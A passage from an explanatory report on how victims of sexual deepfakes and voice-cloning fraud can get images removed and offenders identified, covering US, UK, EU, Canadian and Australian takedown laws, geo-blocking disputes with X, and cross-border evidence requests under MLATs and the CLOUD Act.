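The copyright owner is normally whoever took the picture. If the holiday photograph was a selfie, the Manchester woman can send the notice herself. If a friend took it, the friend has to send the notice or authorise her to. If the fake keeps only her face and puts it on another body, it is open to dispute how much of the photograph remains.

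The poster can object with a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the content after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. But the counter-notice must include the poster's name and address and an agreement to be sued in an American court, which few anonymous makers of sexual deepfakes will want to provide. Platforms often forward copyright notices to the poster with the sender's details included, so a victim who is afraid of the poster should send the notice through an agent or use another route.

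| | US Take It Down Act | UK Online Safety Act | EU Digital Services Act | US copyright notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can send it | The person shown, or her representative | The person shown, or her representative | Anyone | The copyright owner or an agent |
| Deadline | 48 hours | 48 hours | None fixed | None fixed |
| Copies | Known identical copies | The same or substantially the same | Only the items in the notice | Only the items in the notice |
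| How the poster can object | No procedure in the Act | The platform's complaints procedure | The platform's complaints procedure, then an outside dispute body | Counter-notice |
| Consequence of a false notice | None specific | None specific | Platforms must suspend people who often send baseless notices | Liability for damages if the sender knew it was false |

### Complaining to a regulator

If a platform does nothing for 48 hours, an American or foreign victim can report it to the FTC. On 19 May 2026 the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for receiving them. Before the deadline, it had sent only reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, X and Reddit.

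The next day the FTC (2026) sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudify tools. In its standard letter, the FTC (2026) told each company that it appeared to be a covered platform and to have no process for people to request the removal of images on it. The FTC didn't accuse the companies of making fake nudes or formally find a violation, and it gave them 48 hours to get in touch.

That is a roundabout way to attack a nudify tool, because a company could comply by adding a removal form and go on selling fakes. A company that publishes nothing and sends each picture privately to the customer who ordered it could also argue that the Act doesn't cover it. The FTC would answer that the Act includes services that make such images "available" in the regular course of business. No court seems to have ruled on the point.

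The letters still help the FTC seek civil penalties. It can collect them only from a company that knew, or should have known, that the rule prohibited its conduct, and a company that received a letter will struggle to plead ignorance. But the FTC sent only 12, while the Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted 181 sites. The FTC has not named the recipients, so outsiders can't check whether any of them changed.

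By early December 2026, the FTC had announced no lawsuits or fines against platforms under the Act. Its later work has been mostly educational. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and in October it announced an event to explain the Act to librarians. Federal prosecutors, who enforce the separate criminal part of the Act, moved faster and had a conviction within weeks of the platform deadline. Six months is not long for a regulator to build a case, and the FTC may be investigating in private. Until it brings a case, a company inclined to ignore requests has only the agency's word that doing so is expensive. British complainants have another reason for doubt, because the FTC describes its mission as protecting Americans and may put their complaints first.

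Ofcom doesn't settle individual complaints, but it uses them to decide whom to investigate. It opened an enforcement programme on intimate images on 9 September, focusing on pornographic and messaging services. By 26 October, according to Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026), it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two pornographic ones, which it did not name. Several of the 25 were installing StopNCII's system.

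Several others had chosen geo-blocking, which hides a site from users who appear to be in a particular country. This removes their British visitors and most of Ofcom's reason to pursue them, but images of a British woman can stay up for everyone else. Ofcom is monitoring the blocks. It also plans to consult by the end of 2026 on adding the 48-hour rule to its codes, so for now providers have a legal duty without detailed official advice on how to meet it.

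Australia's eSafety Commissioner takes complaints from individuals and can order a service to remove an intimate image within 24 hours.

### How much actually comes down

The Revenge Porn Helpline's removal rate of over 94 per cent is the most encouraging figure available, but a victim acting alone is unlikely to match it, because the helpline's staff do this every day and know whom to contact at the platforms. Their clients are also a small minority of victims. SWGfL research quoted by Ofcom (2026) suggests that more than 369,000 women in the UK experience this abuse every year. The removal rate for deepfakes alone could also be quite different.

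Microsoft said that by the end of August 2024 it had acted on 268,899 images in Bing after checking them against StopNCII's hashes. That shows hash matching works at scale, but nobody knows what share of copies it catches, because undetected copies can't be counted.

South Korea runs a state service that sends takedown requests for victims. In 2024 its Digital Sex Crime Victim Support Center helped 10,305 people, 1,384 of them with faked or edited images, up from 423 the year before. It handled about 300,000 deletion requests. That figure too measures the work done rather than how many images came down. Much of the material is on foreign servers, where Korean officials can ask for deletion but can't compel it. When a foreign site refuses, they have Korean internet providers block it, which leaves the image available in other countries.

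In 2024, Li Qiwei and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested how X responds to reports of non-consensual nude images. They generated nude images of people who do not exist, posted 50 of them on X from their own accounts, and reported every one. They reported 25 through X's form for non-consensual nudity and the other 25 through copyright notices. X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours but had removed none of the others after three weeks.

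The study covered one platform and a small number of pictures from accounts with hardly any followers, and the law has since changed. At the time, X had a policy against such images but no federal duty to enforce it, whereas ignoring a copyright notice could cost it money. The images in both groups were of the same kind, so the difference in results almost certainly came from the form used to report them. This is good evidence for setting a legal deadline for removing intimate images, as Congress did the following year. Repeating the experiment with the new request forms would give better evidence of compliance than official announcements do.

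### False claims and over-removal

A platform that must act within 48 hours, and is penalized only for leaving material up, will delete some material it should have kept. The US Act makes this more likely. According to a summary on the legal site Mondaq, a platform that removes an image in good faith is not liable even if the image later proves lawful.

Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a request is valid. If the FTC penalised every violation in full, refusing would have an expected cost of about $530 and deleting would cost nothing. The FTC will not penalise every violation, so the real figure is far lower, but deleting is still cheaper. A company that deletes images without reviewing the requests also saves the moderator's pay.

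The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made this objection while the bill was in Congress, and warned that people would use the process against lawful speech they dislike. President Trump weakened the case for the bill in March 2025 when he told Congress that he meant to use it himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of intimate image abuse, opposed the removal part of the Act, though it supported the criminal part. It feared that the government would enforce the duty selectively, and that victims would be promised removals that unfriendly platforms would not carry out.

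Supporters reply that the Act covers only sexual images of identifiable people, which excludes nearly all political speech. A platform can also restore a lawful picture it removed by mistake, but it can't delete a fake from the phones of everyone who saved it. Many large platforms already ban all nudity, so they lose little by deleting more of it.

Adult performers have the strongest grounds for complaint. A moderator can see that a picture is sexual, but not whether the person in it agreed to publication, and a jealous former partner or a hostile viewer can claim to represent the performer.

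Britain has tried to plan for false reports. A provider can refuse a report if it considers that the content is not an intimate image shared without consent, or that the reporter is neither the person shown nor her representative. Ministers can require more evidence in reports if people start to abuse the system. Nobody at StopNCII sees the pictures, so someone could submit the hash of a politician's press photograph. Under Ofcom's rules, the first time a picture matches a hash that nobody has verified, the platform should treat the picture as suspect and have it reviewed. It should also try to get wrong hashes deleted from the database, and review the accuracy of its matching at least every six months.

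No one knows how often people make false requests under the American Act, because it does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or refuse. Congress could require those figures and give posters a way to object without changing the 48-hour deadline. The copyright system has let posters object since 1998, and it still removed every picture in the Michigan experiment.

### The Manchester woman and the actor

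Once she has saved her evidence, the Manchester woman can send the large US platform one request that meets both the American and the British requirements. She can also submit the images to StopNCII, using the original pictures rather than her screenshots, because a screenshot that includes a menu bar may not match the posted copies. The images will probably be gone from the large platform within a few days.

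Getting the image off the small site is harder. Both laws may well cover it, but its owner doesn't answer email and is unlikely to meet a deadline. She can report him to the FTC and Ofcom and ask the search engines to delist his pages. After that, she needs somebody who can act against the firms that keep the site online.

The cloned actor can use hardly any of these remedies. The adverts are not sexual, so neither 48-hour rule applies and StopNCII won't accept the images. Copyright helps only if the fraudsters reused footage from old interviews, and then the broadcaster that owns it has to send the notice. A cloned voice that speaks new words contains no recording that anyone can claim.

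The European notice is the actor's best legal route because it covers all illegal content, including fraud and breaches of a person's right to their own image. But it applies only to the adverts it identifies, and new ones appear under new accounts. To catch those, the actor depends on the social network's own detection, such as Meta's scheme for public figures. The network decides whom to enrol and how strict the matching is, and it earns money from the adverts that get through.

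## Blocking in one country or removal everywhere

When a platform agrees to act on a complaint, it can delete the image for everyone or geo-block it only in the country where the complaint was made. Platforms generally delete material that breaks their own rules. When a foreign court or regulator orders them to remove something their rules allow, they tend to geo-block it. A victim can therefore win a legal order while people in most of the world can still see the image.

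### How a geo-block works, and how it leaks

To block a picture in one country, a platform looks up the IP address of each visitor who opens the post, which is the number used to route data to their connection. Internet providers hold these numbers in large batches, and specialist firms sell databases that match each batch to a country. If the address belongs to the blocked country, the platform sends a short notice instead of the picture. Some services also check the country in the account settings or the phone's location. Platforms can withhold a function in the same way, as X did in January 2026 with some of Grok's image editing.

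Looking up a user's location usually gives the right country but is less reliable for smaller areas. X told a tribunal in British Columbia that it could not block an image in a single province, so it blocked the image across Canada.

The best-known way round a block is a virtual private network (VPN), which passes a user's traffic through a server that may be in another country. The platform receives the server's address, so the user appears to be there. Many people use VPNs for work or privacy, so they can get past a block without meaning to. Travellers can too. If the Manchester woman's images are blocked only in Britain, a colleague who opens the link on holiday in Spain will see them. Phones on a foreign contract often route their data through the home network, so a Spanish visitor to Manchester may also see them.

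Platforms usually block particular posts, so a new copy is visible everywhere until somebody reports it or hash matching catches it. Blocking a post in one country also leaves it visible to people abroad who know the victim, such as relatives, old classmates or managers at a foreign head office. For a woman who has emigrated, the people whose opinion matters most to her may all live outside the country where the post is blocked.

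### An order against X in British Columbia

British Columbia's Intimate Images Protection Act lets a victim apply online to the Civil Resolution Tribunal for an order against the person who shared an image and the platforms that show it. The Act covers images altered in any way, which includes deepfakes, according to *Sharing Someone's Intimate Images in B.C. Now Costs Up to $75,000* (Lee, 2026).

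An activist posted a picture that showed the head of one applicant, a transgender woman the tribunal calls TR, on a masculine body. The tribunal thought the picture "relatively benign" out of context but harmful in the way the activist used it, CP24 (2025) reported, and ordered the activist to pay her C$7,500. In March 2025 the tribunal's vice-chair, Eric Regehr, also ordered platforms and search engines to remove the picture, delete it and drop it from search results.

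X had the order by 14 April and promptly blocked the post in Canada. One account kept posting the picture, TR kept reporting it, and X blocked posts on six more days up to 9 June. X deleted none of the posts in response to the order. TR, who had no lawyer, asked the tribunal to penalise the company.

In *Re X Corp* (2025), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal on 4 September 2025, X offered a thin defence. It argued that the province's authority ends at its borders, so the order could only require a local block. X made this argument in the comment box of an online form and ignored several invitations to add evidence. Regehr considered it a constitutional argument, which the tribunal has no power to hear, so he presumed that the Act was valid and that he could make an order with worldwide effect. The remaining question was simple, because he had ordered X to remove the picture and X had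 only blocked it locally.

Regehr gave X little credit for the block. Part of the harm, he wrote, is knowing that people might see the picture, and TR knew that most of the world's population still could. He also accepted her point that Canadians could get around the block with a VPN. X already deleted posts that broke its own terms of service, so he saw no technical reason for it to block this post instead of deleting it.

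An organisation can face a penalty of up to C$5,000 a day, capped at C$100,000 per order. At the full rate, X would have reached the cap after 20 days. Regehr counted 92 days, ending when X filed its defence in July, so about C$1,075 a day was enough to reach the cap. The money goes to the province, not to TR, but she could apply for another penalty if X kept refusing.

In November 2025, X asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to quash the penalty. Its main argument, according to The Canadian Press, was that worldwide orders would undermine other countries' sovereignty and threaten free speech everywhere. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, joined the case to defend the Act and said in a B.C. government statement that blocking an image only within the province was not enough.

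While that case was pending, TR applied for a second penalty of C$100,000, and on 2 November 2026 Regehr turned her down. *X can't be ordered to delete intimate image from platform* (Steacy, 2026) reports that X had now filed much more evidence, including an affidavit from a legal expert who considered the picture lawful in the United States. The expert noted that American courts had refused to enforce orders about online content because the First Amendment protects more speech than Canadian law does. Regehr found that X still had not met the strict terms of the order, since the picture was still up, but had made "every reasonable effort" to comply, a phrase from the tribunal's rules on penalties. In 2025 he had found that the same conduct failed the same test.

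Comity, the restraint courts show towards the laws and interests of other states, explains the change. X had first argued that the province lacked the power to make such a law, an argument Regehr could not consider. This time it argued that he should take other countries' interests into account when interpreting the law and judging what was reasonable, which a tribunal can do without ruling on the constitution.

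News reports disagree about whether Regehr reversed the first penalty. The Canadian Press (2026) and Global News' *B.C. ruling reverses $100K penalty issued to X* both report that he did. Steacy reports that he dismissed TR's application for an additional penalty, and that no court had yet published a decision on X's challenge to the first. Her account is probably correct, because it explains what TR had applied for and distinguishes the two proceedings.

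X also wanted TR to pay its legal fees of roughly US$119,000. Regehr refused, partly because such an award could deter other victims. The fees exceeded the C$100,000 that X stood to lose, so X was presumably paying to avoid a precedent.

The decision is less discouraging for victims of sexual deepfakes than it looks, because it relied on evidence that TR's picture was lawful in the United States. A realistic sexual deepfake usually isn't lawful there under the Take It Down Act, so a Canadian order to delete one everywhere would mostly require X to do what American law already requires.

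### The stabbing video in Australia

Regehr supported his view with a court's finding that a worldwide order would govern a foreign company's operations in a foreign country. He was almost certainly citing the Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), in which Justice Kennett used nearly the same words.

In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a sermon in a Sydney church, and an 11-second video of the attack spread online. Australia's eSafety Commissioner asked platforms to take it down. Meta and Reddit deleted the posts she had identified, according to her *Applicants submissions Interlocutory Hearing*. X agreed only to hide 65 posts from users with Australian IP addresses. The commissioner went to court, and on 22 April Justice Kennett temporarily ordered X to hide the posts from all its users. On 13 May he refused to extend the order.

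Kennett agreed with the commissioner that the geo-block did not fully remove the video. Under Australia's Online Safety Act, material is "removed" when no user in Australia can reach it, and he took this to include everyone physically in the country, even people using VPNs. But the commissioner's notice could only require "all reasonable steps" towards removal, and he decided that deleting the posts worldwide was more than Australia could reasonably demand. It would let the commissioner choose what people with no connection to Australia could see, and he reasoned that Parliament would have to say so clearly if it wanted to give her that power.

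Kennett also doubted that a worldwide order would work. Experts for both sides agreed that no American court would enforce it, and people could still find the video on other sites. The Conversation noted that the commissioner later dropped the case, so it never reached a final judgment.

X's critics and the judge both thought the company could have deleted the posts voluntarily. *Global content orders* (2024), an analysis from Bond University in Australia, argued that the footage had no free-speech value and noted that X supported the Christchurch Call, a pledge by governments and technology companies to remove terrorist content. Kennett accepted that X could easily justify deletion and would break no American law, but that did not allow Australia to compel it.

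The video differs from an intimate image in ways that matter for comity. It showed a public event, and X's lawyers told the court that the bishop wanted it to stay online. The commissioner's separate power over intimate images depends on a link to Australia, such as a victim who lives there. But the wording of that power also includes "reasonable steps", so X could make the same argument again. Both the Australian and the Canadian cases depended on the word "reasonable", which gave the decision-maker room to consider comity. A legislature that wants worldwide deletion would do better to say so expressly in the statute and specify the penalty for refusing.

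### What higher courts have allowed

Canada's highest court had gone further in 2017, upholding a worldwide removal order against Google. Equustek, a small British Columbia technology company, accused a former distributor, Datalink, of selling copies of its products. Datalink left the province, ignored court orders and kept selling online. Google removed 345 of Datalink's web pages from the Canadian version of its search engine, but Datalink moved its material to new pages, and buyers abroad could still find its sites. A British Columbia judge then ordered Google to drop Datalink's websites from search results everywhere.

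The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order by seven votes to two (Tomlinson, 2017, *Google Inc v Equustek Solutions, Supreme Court upholds worldwide Google blocking injunction*). The majority reasoned that a court can forbid conduct anywhere in the world if its order would not work otherwise (quoted in Goodmans, *Global Effects of Google’s Interlocutory Injunction*). The judges added that preventing irreparable harm to Equustek far outweighed any concern about free expression. Google could ask the British Columbia court to change the order if it could show that the order forced it to break another country's law.

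Google went to a federal court in California instead. In November 2017 a judge there found the order unenforceable in the United States because it conflicted with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for other people's content. Equustek did not take part in the case. The British Columbia court then refused to change its own order, since American law allowed Google to show the links but did not require it to. Neither court could cancel the other's ruling. Fleming, in *Google v. Equustek; Jurisdiction over the global internet*, calls the Canadian decision the leading one in the world on global removal, though his firm seems to have acted for Equustek. Techdirt's *X And Canada Fight Over Takedowns And They’re Both Wrong* describes a standoff that remains unresolved because companies have mostly complied with such orders instead of fighting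 each one.

Regehr did not apply *Equustek* in 2025 because the order against Google came from a court's general power to grant injunctions, whereas the tribunal has only the powers in its statute. A victim in British Columbia who can afford a lawyer might still be able to rely on *Equustek* by asking the province's Supreme Court for an injunction.

The EU Court of Justice has mostly left national authorities to decide whether removal should be worldwide. *Google v CNIL* (2019) concerned a €100,000 fine that France's data protection regulator imposed on Google for removing search results about individuals from its European sites only. The court held that EU law requires removal across the Union but not worldwide. Google also had to prevent searchers in the Union from reaching the results through its other sites, or at least seriously discourage them. EU law does not, however, forbid a national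 authority to order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

Nine days later, in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*, the same court considered insults posted on Facebook about an Austrian politician. Facebook had blocked the post in Austria. The judges held that the EU's e-commerce rules did not prevent an Austrian court from ordering worldwide removal, as long as it respected international law. They did not say when international law would allow such an order, so victims cannot tell from the ruling whether they could get one.

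The Digital Services Act has since limited orders to remove illegal content to what is strictly necessary for their purpose. Under the Act's preamble, a national order should normally apply only in the country that makes it, unless the content is illegal under EU law itself or the rights at stake require a wider order. A victim of a sexual deepfake could reasonably argue that her rights require one, because a block in one member state leaves the image available to people she knows in other countries.

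### Viewer, victim, uploader or everywhere

Most of these disputes are about where the viewer is. The Australian judgment limited the state to protecting people within its territory, and *Google v CNIL* did much the same for the EU. That limit suits the stabbing video, because the commissioner wanted to spare people in Australia from watching it. It suits intimate images badly, because a victim in Manchester is harmed when people in Madrid look at a fake of her, even if nobody in Britain can see it.

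An order can instead depend on where the victim lives. British Columbia's order against Clearview covered images of people in the province, wherever the company kept them. For sexual deepfakes, this rule would let each country order worldwide deletion of images of its own residents only. Countries would rarely give conflicting orders about the same picture, but platforms would need to check where a person lives.

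In 2019 the Delhi High Court used a different connection, the place of upload. The yoga teacher Baba Ramdev had complained about defamatory videos, and the court ordered Facebook, Google and Twitter to delete worldwide any that were uploaded from India and to block in India any that were uploaded from abroad. It reasoned that a person who publishes from India can't complain if Indian law applies to the material elsewhere. But an uploader could avoid worldwide deletion by using a foreign VPN, and the same rule would give the Manchester woman only a British block if the man who made her images lives in Brazil.

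| What limits the order | Example | What the platform must do | Main weakness for a victim of a sexual deepfake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the viewer is | Australia, 2024; *Google v CNIL* | Hide the material within the territory | People abroad who know her can still see it |
| Where the victim lives | The order against Clearview | Delete images of residents everywhere | Countries define an intimate image differently |
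| Where the uploader was | Delhi High Court, 2019 | Delete local uploads everywhere, block the rest | Uploaders can hide or be abroad |
| Nothing | *Equustek*; British Columbia's 2025 order against X | Delete the material for everyone | Foreign courts may refuse to enforce it |

### Do global orders export the strictest law?

X predicted in its British Columbia petition that if any court can order worldwide removal, the internet will show only what the most restrictive country allows. X gave the example of a hostile government demanding the removal of statements by a Canadian prime minister.

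In Brazil, a national block that users could get around led to a worldwide order covering political speech. In 2020 Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice who was investigating false news and threats against the court, ordered Facebook and Twitter to block accounts of supporters of Jair Bolsonaro, then the president. The companies blocked the accounts in Brazil, but Brazilians could still see them by changing their location settings, so Moraes demanded a worldwide block. Facebook objected but gave in after he threatened a local employee with criminal liability.

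The Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee has made the most detailed case that foreign states are restricting what Americans can read online. Its 2024 staff report published sealed Brazilian orders obtained from X. In a 2025 report, it argued that the Digital Services Act also affects Americans, because platforms prefer one set of rules for the whole world. Both reports are partisan. The first attacks the Biden administration in its title and relies mainly on evidence from X, which was in open conflict with the Brazilian justice Alexandre de Moraes. The orders are still useful evidence, because they were secret and outsiders could not otherwise have checked what he demanded. The 2025 report's argument is harder to support, because a company that adopts a stricter worldwide policy to save money has not been ordered to apply it worldwide.

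The Brazilian episode also shows that X's prediction is too broad. Facebook gave in because it had an employee in Brazil and a large market there. Many governments have stricter speech laws than Brazil but could not have forced Facebook to comply. The danger comes from restrictive states where a company has enough staff, money or users to be vulnerable, and that group is growing as more countries require platforms to appoint local representatives.

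Campaigners for victims can reply that intimate images are a narrow category. Almost nobody defends a sexual deepfake of a private person as a contribution to public debate, and the large platforms already forbid such images. The US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2, with support from nearly all the Republicans who object to foreign censorship. Under Ryngaert's test, a worldwide order to delete such an image should be permissible, since few governments would protest.

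Countries define intimate images differently, though. TR's picture counted as one in British Columbia but was, on X's evidence, lawful in the United States. Australia's law can treat a photograph of a woman without her headscarf as an intimate image if she always wears one in public for religious reasons. That is a sensible protection for her, but a government that polices women's clothing could use a similar definition to demand the deletion of protest photographs. Courts could reduce this risk by ordering worldwide deletion only when the image is also illegal in the platform's home country, and a local block otherwise. That rule would deny TR worldwide deletion, which is a real drawback, but most victims of realistic sexual deepfakes on American platforms would get it.

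How widely the image is removed may depend on which legal notice the Manchester woman sends. The duties in Britain's Online Safety Act apply to a service only as it operates in the United Kingdom or affects users there, so a platform could probably comply with the British 48-hour rule by blocking the image only in the United Kingdom. The American Act requires platforms to "remove" the image and contains no such limit. Her best route to worldwide deletion is therefore to cite the American Act and the platform's own rules, then check from a foreign connection that the image is gone.

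Blocking content country by country would help the cloned actor's audience more than the Manchester woman. The social network sells adverts by country, so it can stop showing one in Japan without relying on anybody to find it. But the fraudsters can move their budget to a country that has not complained, and will go on using the actor's face to sell the scheme there.

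## Finding out who did it: evidence held abroad

Even if every copy of the images came down, the Manchester woman would not know who made them, and he could make more. To find him, the police usually need records from the company that hosts the anonymous account, and that company is often American.

British police have had little success investigating images made with Grok. IBTimes UK's *Grok Deepfake Victims Left Without Justice* (2026) reported in late September that several investigations had failed to identify or prosecute a suspect. Victims described unanswered requests to X, and some of the users were anonymous or overseas. Many of the images date from the weeks around New Year 2026, but creating or requesting one became an offence only on 6 February, according to Ofcom, so police could pursue earlier cases only for sharing. In January, Greater Manchester Police (2026) said in response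 to a freedom of information request that it held no information on investigations into images "nudified" with Grok. Either it had no such investigations, or its records didn't show which tool a suspect had used.

American investigators can get evidence from American companies more easily. Court Watch's *FBI got Grok to hand over prompts used to create nonconsensual porn* describes a man accused of a long harassment campaign against another man. The FBI got a search warrant for his conversations with Grok and received the prompts behind about 200 pornographic videos of a woman who closely resembled the victim's wife. A detective in Manchester can't get such a warrant, because British courts can't enforce their orders in the United States.

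### What the company's records show

Subscriber data covers the information the user entered when opening the account, any payment details, and the times and IP addresses of logins. Content data covers messages, uploaded photographs and prompts. The police mostly need subscriber data to identify the owner of an anonymous account, but they may well need content data to prove that the owner made a fake rather than reposted one.

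A user can invent a name, so the IP address is often the most useful item in an online service's records. It identifies an internet provider, whose records show which customer had that address at the time. The police therefore need records from both companies, and the provider may be in Britain even when the service is in Texas. Mobile networks often put many phones behind one address, in which case the police also need the exact time and the connection's port number. If the user connected through a VPN, the address leads only to the VPN company, which may keep no logs.

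The US Stored Communications Act lets an American provider voluntarily give subscriber data and login records to a foreign police force. It bars the provider from giving content to a foreign government except in narrow cases, such as an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The Manchester police can therefore ask the platform directly for the login records, and many large platforms have an online form for such requests. If the company ignores the request, as X reportedly did, the police have to go through the American authorities.

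### A treaty request, step by step

A mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT) is an agreement under which one state's authorities gather evidence for another's criminal case. Britain and the United States signed theirs in 1994. A request for the platform's records goes through these steps:

1. The police officer opens a criminal investigation, records the web addresses of the posts and asks the platform to preserve the account's data.
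2. A prosecutor, usually from the Crown Prosecution Service, writes a letter of request. The legal test at this point is low, since the prosecutor needs only reasonable grounds to suspect an offence that somebody is already investigating. But the letter has to satisfy American lawyers later, so it must explain which account, which records and which dates matter, and why.
3. The UK Central Authority, a unit of the Home Office, checks the letter and sends it to the Office of International Affairs in the US Justice Department.
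4. Lawyers in that office decide whether the treaty gives them a reason to refuse and whether the facts would satisfy a US court. If the facts are too thin, they send questions back to Britain.
5. A US government lawyer applies to a federal judge under a 2009 statute on foreign requests. For basic subscriber data, including login addresses, a subpoena for relevant records is enough. For more detailed logs, the judge needs specific facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to the investigation. For content, the judge needs probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the account holds evidence of a crime.
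6. The company finds the records and gives them to the US authorities, who pass them back to Britain.
7. The officer takes the IP address to the internet provider and asks who was using it.

Weak requests stall at step 4. British officers commonly work to a standard of reasonable suspicion, and a letter that would persuade an English magistrate may not show an American judge why this particular account is likely to contain the prompts. A request limited to subscriber data mostly avoids this problem.

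In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that requests for evidence held abroad took about ten months on average, and the European Commission used the same figure in 2018. The Home Office said in 2019 that requests often took between six months and two years. The US Justice Department has since reorganised the work and hired staff, but neither the US nor the UK government seems to publish a current average, so anyone planning a case still has to allow for most of a year.

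### When the logs go first

Companies delete login records on their own schedules. Before it became X, Twitter warned in its guidance for police that it might keep some data, such as IP logs, only for a very short time. If nobody asks the platform to preserve the records, even a flawless treaty request can arrive after they have been deleted.

Preserving the data is the one quick step in the process. Under the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, member countries run round-the-clock contact points that can ask a company to freeze data while the formal request follows. US law requires a provider to preserve records for 90 days at the request of American authorities, and for another 90 if they renew it. That total of 180 days is well short of a ten-month wait, so the officer has to remember to keep asking the company to hold the file. Most large platforms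 will do so.

Preserving the platform's records doesn't preserve the internet provider's records of who used which IP address. Ministers can require British providers to keep those records for at most 12 months. Until the American company answers, the officer doesn't know which provider or address to ask about, and so can't ask for the right record to be preserved. A treaty request can therefore succeed but produce an address that can no longer be traced to a user.

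The problem is worst with a throwaway account. If the man who posted the Manchester images still uses his account, the platform will have recent logins, and the British records for those logins will still exist. If he opened it, posted four pictures and never came back, every useful record dates from that one evening, and the British ones may already have been deleted.

### Reasons to refuse

A state can refuse to help if the conduct isn't a crime under its own law. The US–British treaty has no general requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries (dual criminality), but the American statute in step 5 allows search warrants only for conduct that federal or state law would punish with more than a year in prison if it happened in the United States.

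Sharing a sexual deepfake is a crime under the Take It Down Act, so a foreign request for evidence about it meets the requirement that the conduct also be criminal in the United States. The Act doesn't cover making a deepfake and keeping it private, so a request about that is harder to justify. The statute on foreign requests refers to "Federal or State law", so a Justice Department lawyer could point to Florida's offence of generating such images. A judge might ask why Florida's law should matter when the company holding the evidence is in Texas, and the answer isn't obvious.

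The second reason is policy. Treaties of this kind generally let a state refuse a request that would harm its essential interests, and the state decides for itself what those are. In April 2026 the US Justice Department refused to help France with its criminal investigation of X.

Paris prosecutors had opened that investigation in January 2025, after a French lawmaker alleged that biased algorithms were distorting what people saw on X. By the time of the refusal, prosecutors had widened it to cover alleged complicity in spreading sexual images of minors and sexually explicit deepfakes, as well as Holocaust denial by Grok, which is a crime in France, according to Petrequin (2026) in *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk*. In February 2026 investigators searched X's Paris offices, and prosecutors then invited its owner, Elon Musk, and its former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary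 interviews on 20 April.

In a letter dated 17 April, the Justice Department accused France of using criminal law "to regulate a public square for the free expression of ideas and opinions", contrary to the First Amendment, and of trying to entangle the United States in a "politically charged" case. *US Justice Department refuses to assist French probe into Musk's X* (Sultan, 2026) takes these quotations from the Wall Street Journal. Neither Musk nor Yaccarino went to Paris.

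Dual criminality explains only part of this. Holocaust denial is lawful in the United States, and using a biased algorithm is hardly a crime there. But spreading sexual images of children is a serious federal crime, and knowingly publishing a sexual deepfake has been a federal crime since 2025. The department could have helped with those parts and refused the rest. Judging by the published quotations, it rejected the whole investigation because it objected to the prosecution of an American platform over what its users and chatbot publish.

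That objection matters less in the Manchester woman's case than it seems to. The French were pursuing a company and its managers, and an xAI official thanked the department for rejecting an attempt "to compel our CEO and several employees" to sit for interviews. A British request for one anonymous user's login records doesn't target the platform, and the US Congress has made the user's conduct a crime. Still, the same office handles both kinds of request, and nobody in Britain can appeal to a court if it refuses.

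The French investigation continues without American help. *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026), a profile of the prosecutor in charge, Johanna Brousse, reported on 28 August that she was calling for Musk's *mise en examen* in a book due out on 2 September. This is the formal step in which a French judge places a suspect under investigation, so Musk had apparently not reached that stage by 28 August. By making the case against him in a book, Brousse also gives X something to quote when it calls the proceedings political.

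*Musk Snubs French Authorities* (Uren, 2026) compares Musk's case with that of Telegram, a messaging service that was notoriously reluctant to cooperate with the authorities until French police arrested its founder, Pavel Durov, in Paris in August 2024. The next month, Telegram announced that it would give the IP addresses and phone numbers of rule-breakers to authorities that made valid legal requests. Uren doubts that France could do the same to Musk, because Durov is a French citizen, whereas Musk is American and has a sympathetic government behind him.

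### The faster routes, and the three-year line

Treaty requests are so slow that governments have been building ways for police to send orders directly to foreign companies. Three are relevant here, and two of them set a threshold at offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lifts the American ban on giving content to a foreign government if that government has signed an agreement under the Act. Britain's agreement came into force in October 2022. A Crown Court judge can now issue an overseas production order directly to an American company, which normally has seven days to comply. No American judge or official reviews the individual order. The company's duty to comply comes from British law, and the agreement removes the excuse that US law forbids it.

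Britain and the United States limited the agreement to "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The English intimate image offences all fall short, with maximums of either two years or six months. The British statute behind these orders also excludes the creating and requesting offences, because it covers only offences that a Crown Court can try, and only magistrates can try these two.

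Making a fake for private use is the offence for which investigators most need foreign evidence and have the least access to it. Unlike a man who posts a fake, a man who makes one for himself may leave no public trace. The only evidence may be the photograph he uploaded and the prompt he typed, which are content data on someone else's server.

British police can use the agreement if they are investigating a more serious crime arising from the same facts. Stalking that causes serious alarm or distress carries up to ten years in prison, controlling behaviour by a partner up to five, and blackmail up to 14. If the person shown is under 18, making an indecent image of a child carries up to ten. That will help against a former partner who has also committed one of these crimes, but not against a colleague who made one set of pictures and shared them once.

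British orders also may not target American citizens or anyone located in the United States. The police have to judge whether the user falls into either group before they send the order, which is awkward when its purpose is to find out who the user is.

The agreement has mainly been used for wiretapping. The Justice Department told Congress that Britain had sent 20,142 requests by mid-October 2024, more than 99 per cent of them for live interception. That leaves a few dozen for stored data, the kind an image case needs.

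Australia has a similar agreement with the United States, in force since January 2024, with the same three-year threshold. Australia's federal offence of transmitting a sexual deepfake carries a maximum sentence of six years, so an Australian detective can send an American company an order for evidence, while a British detective investigating the same conduct can't.

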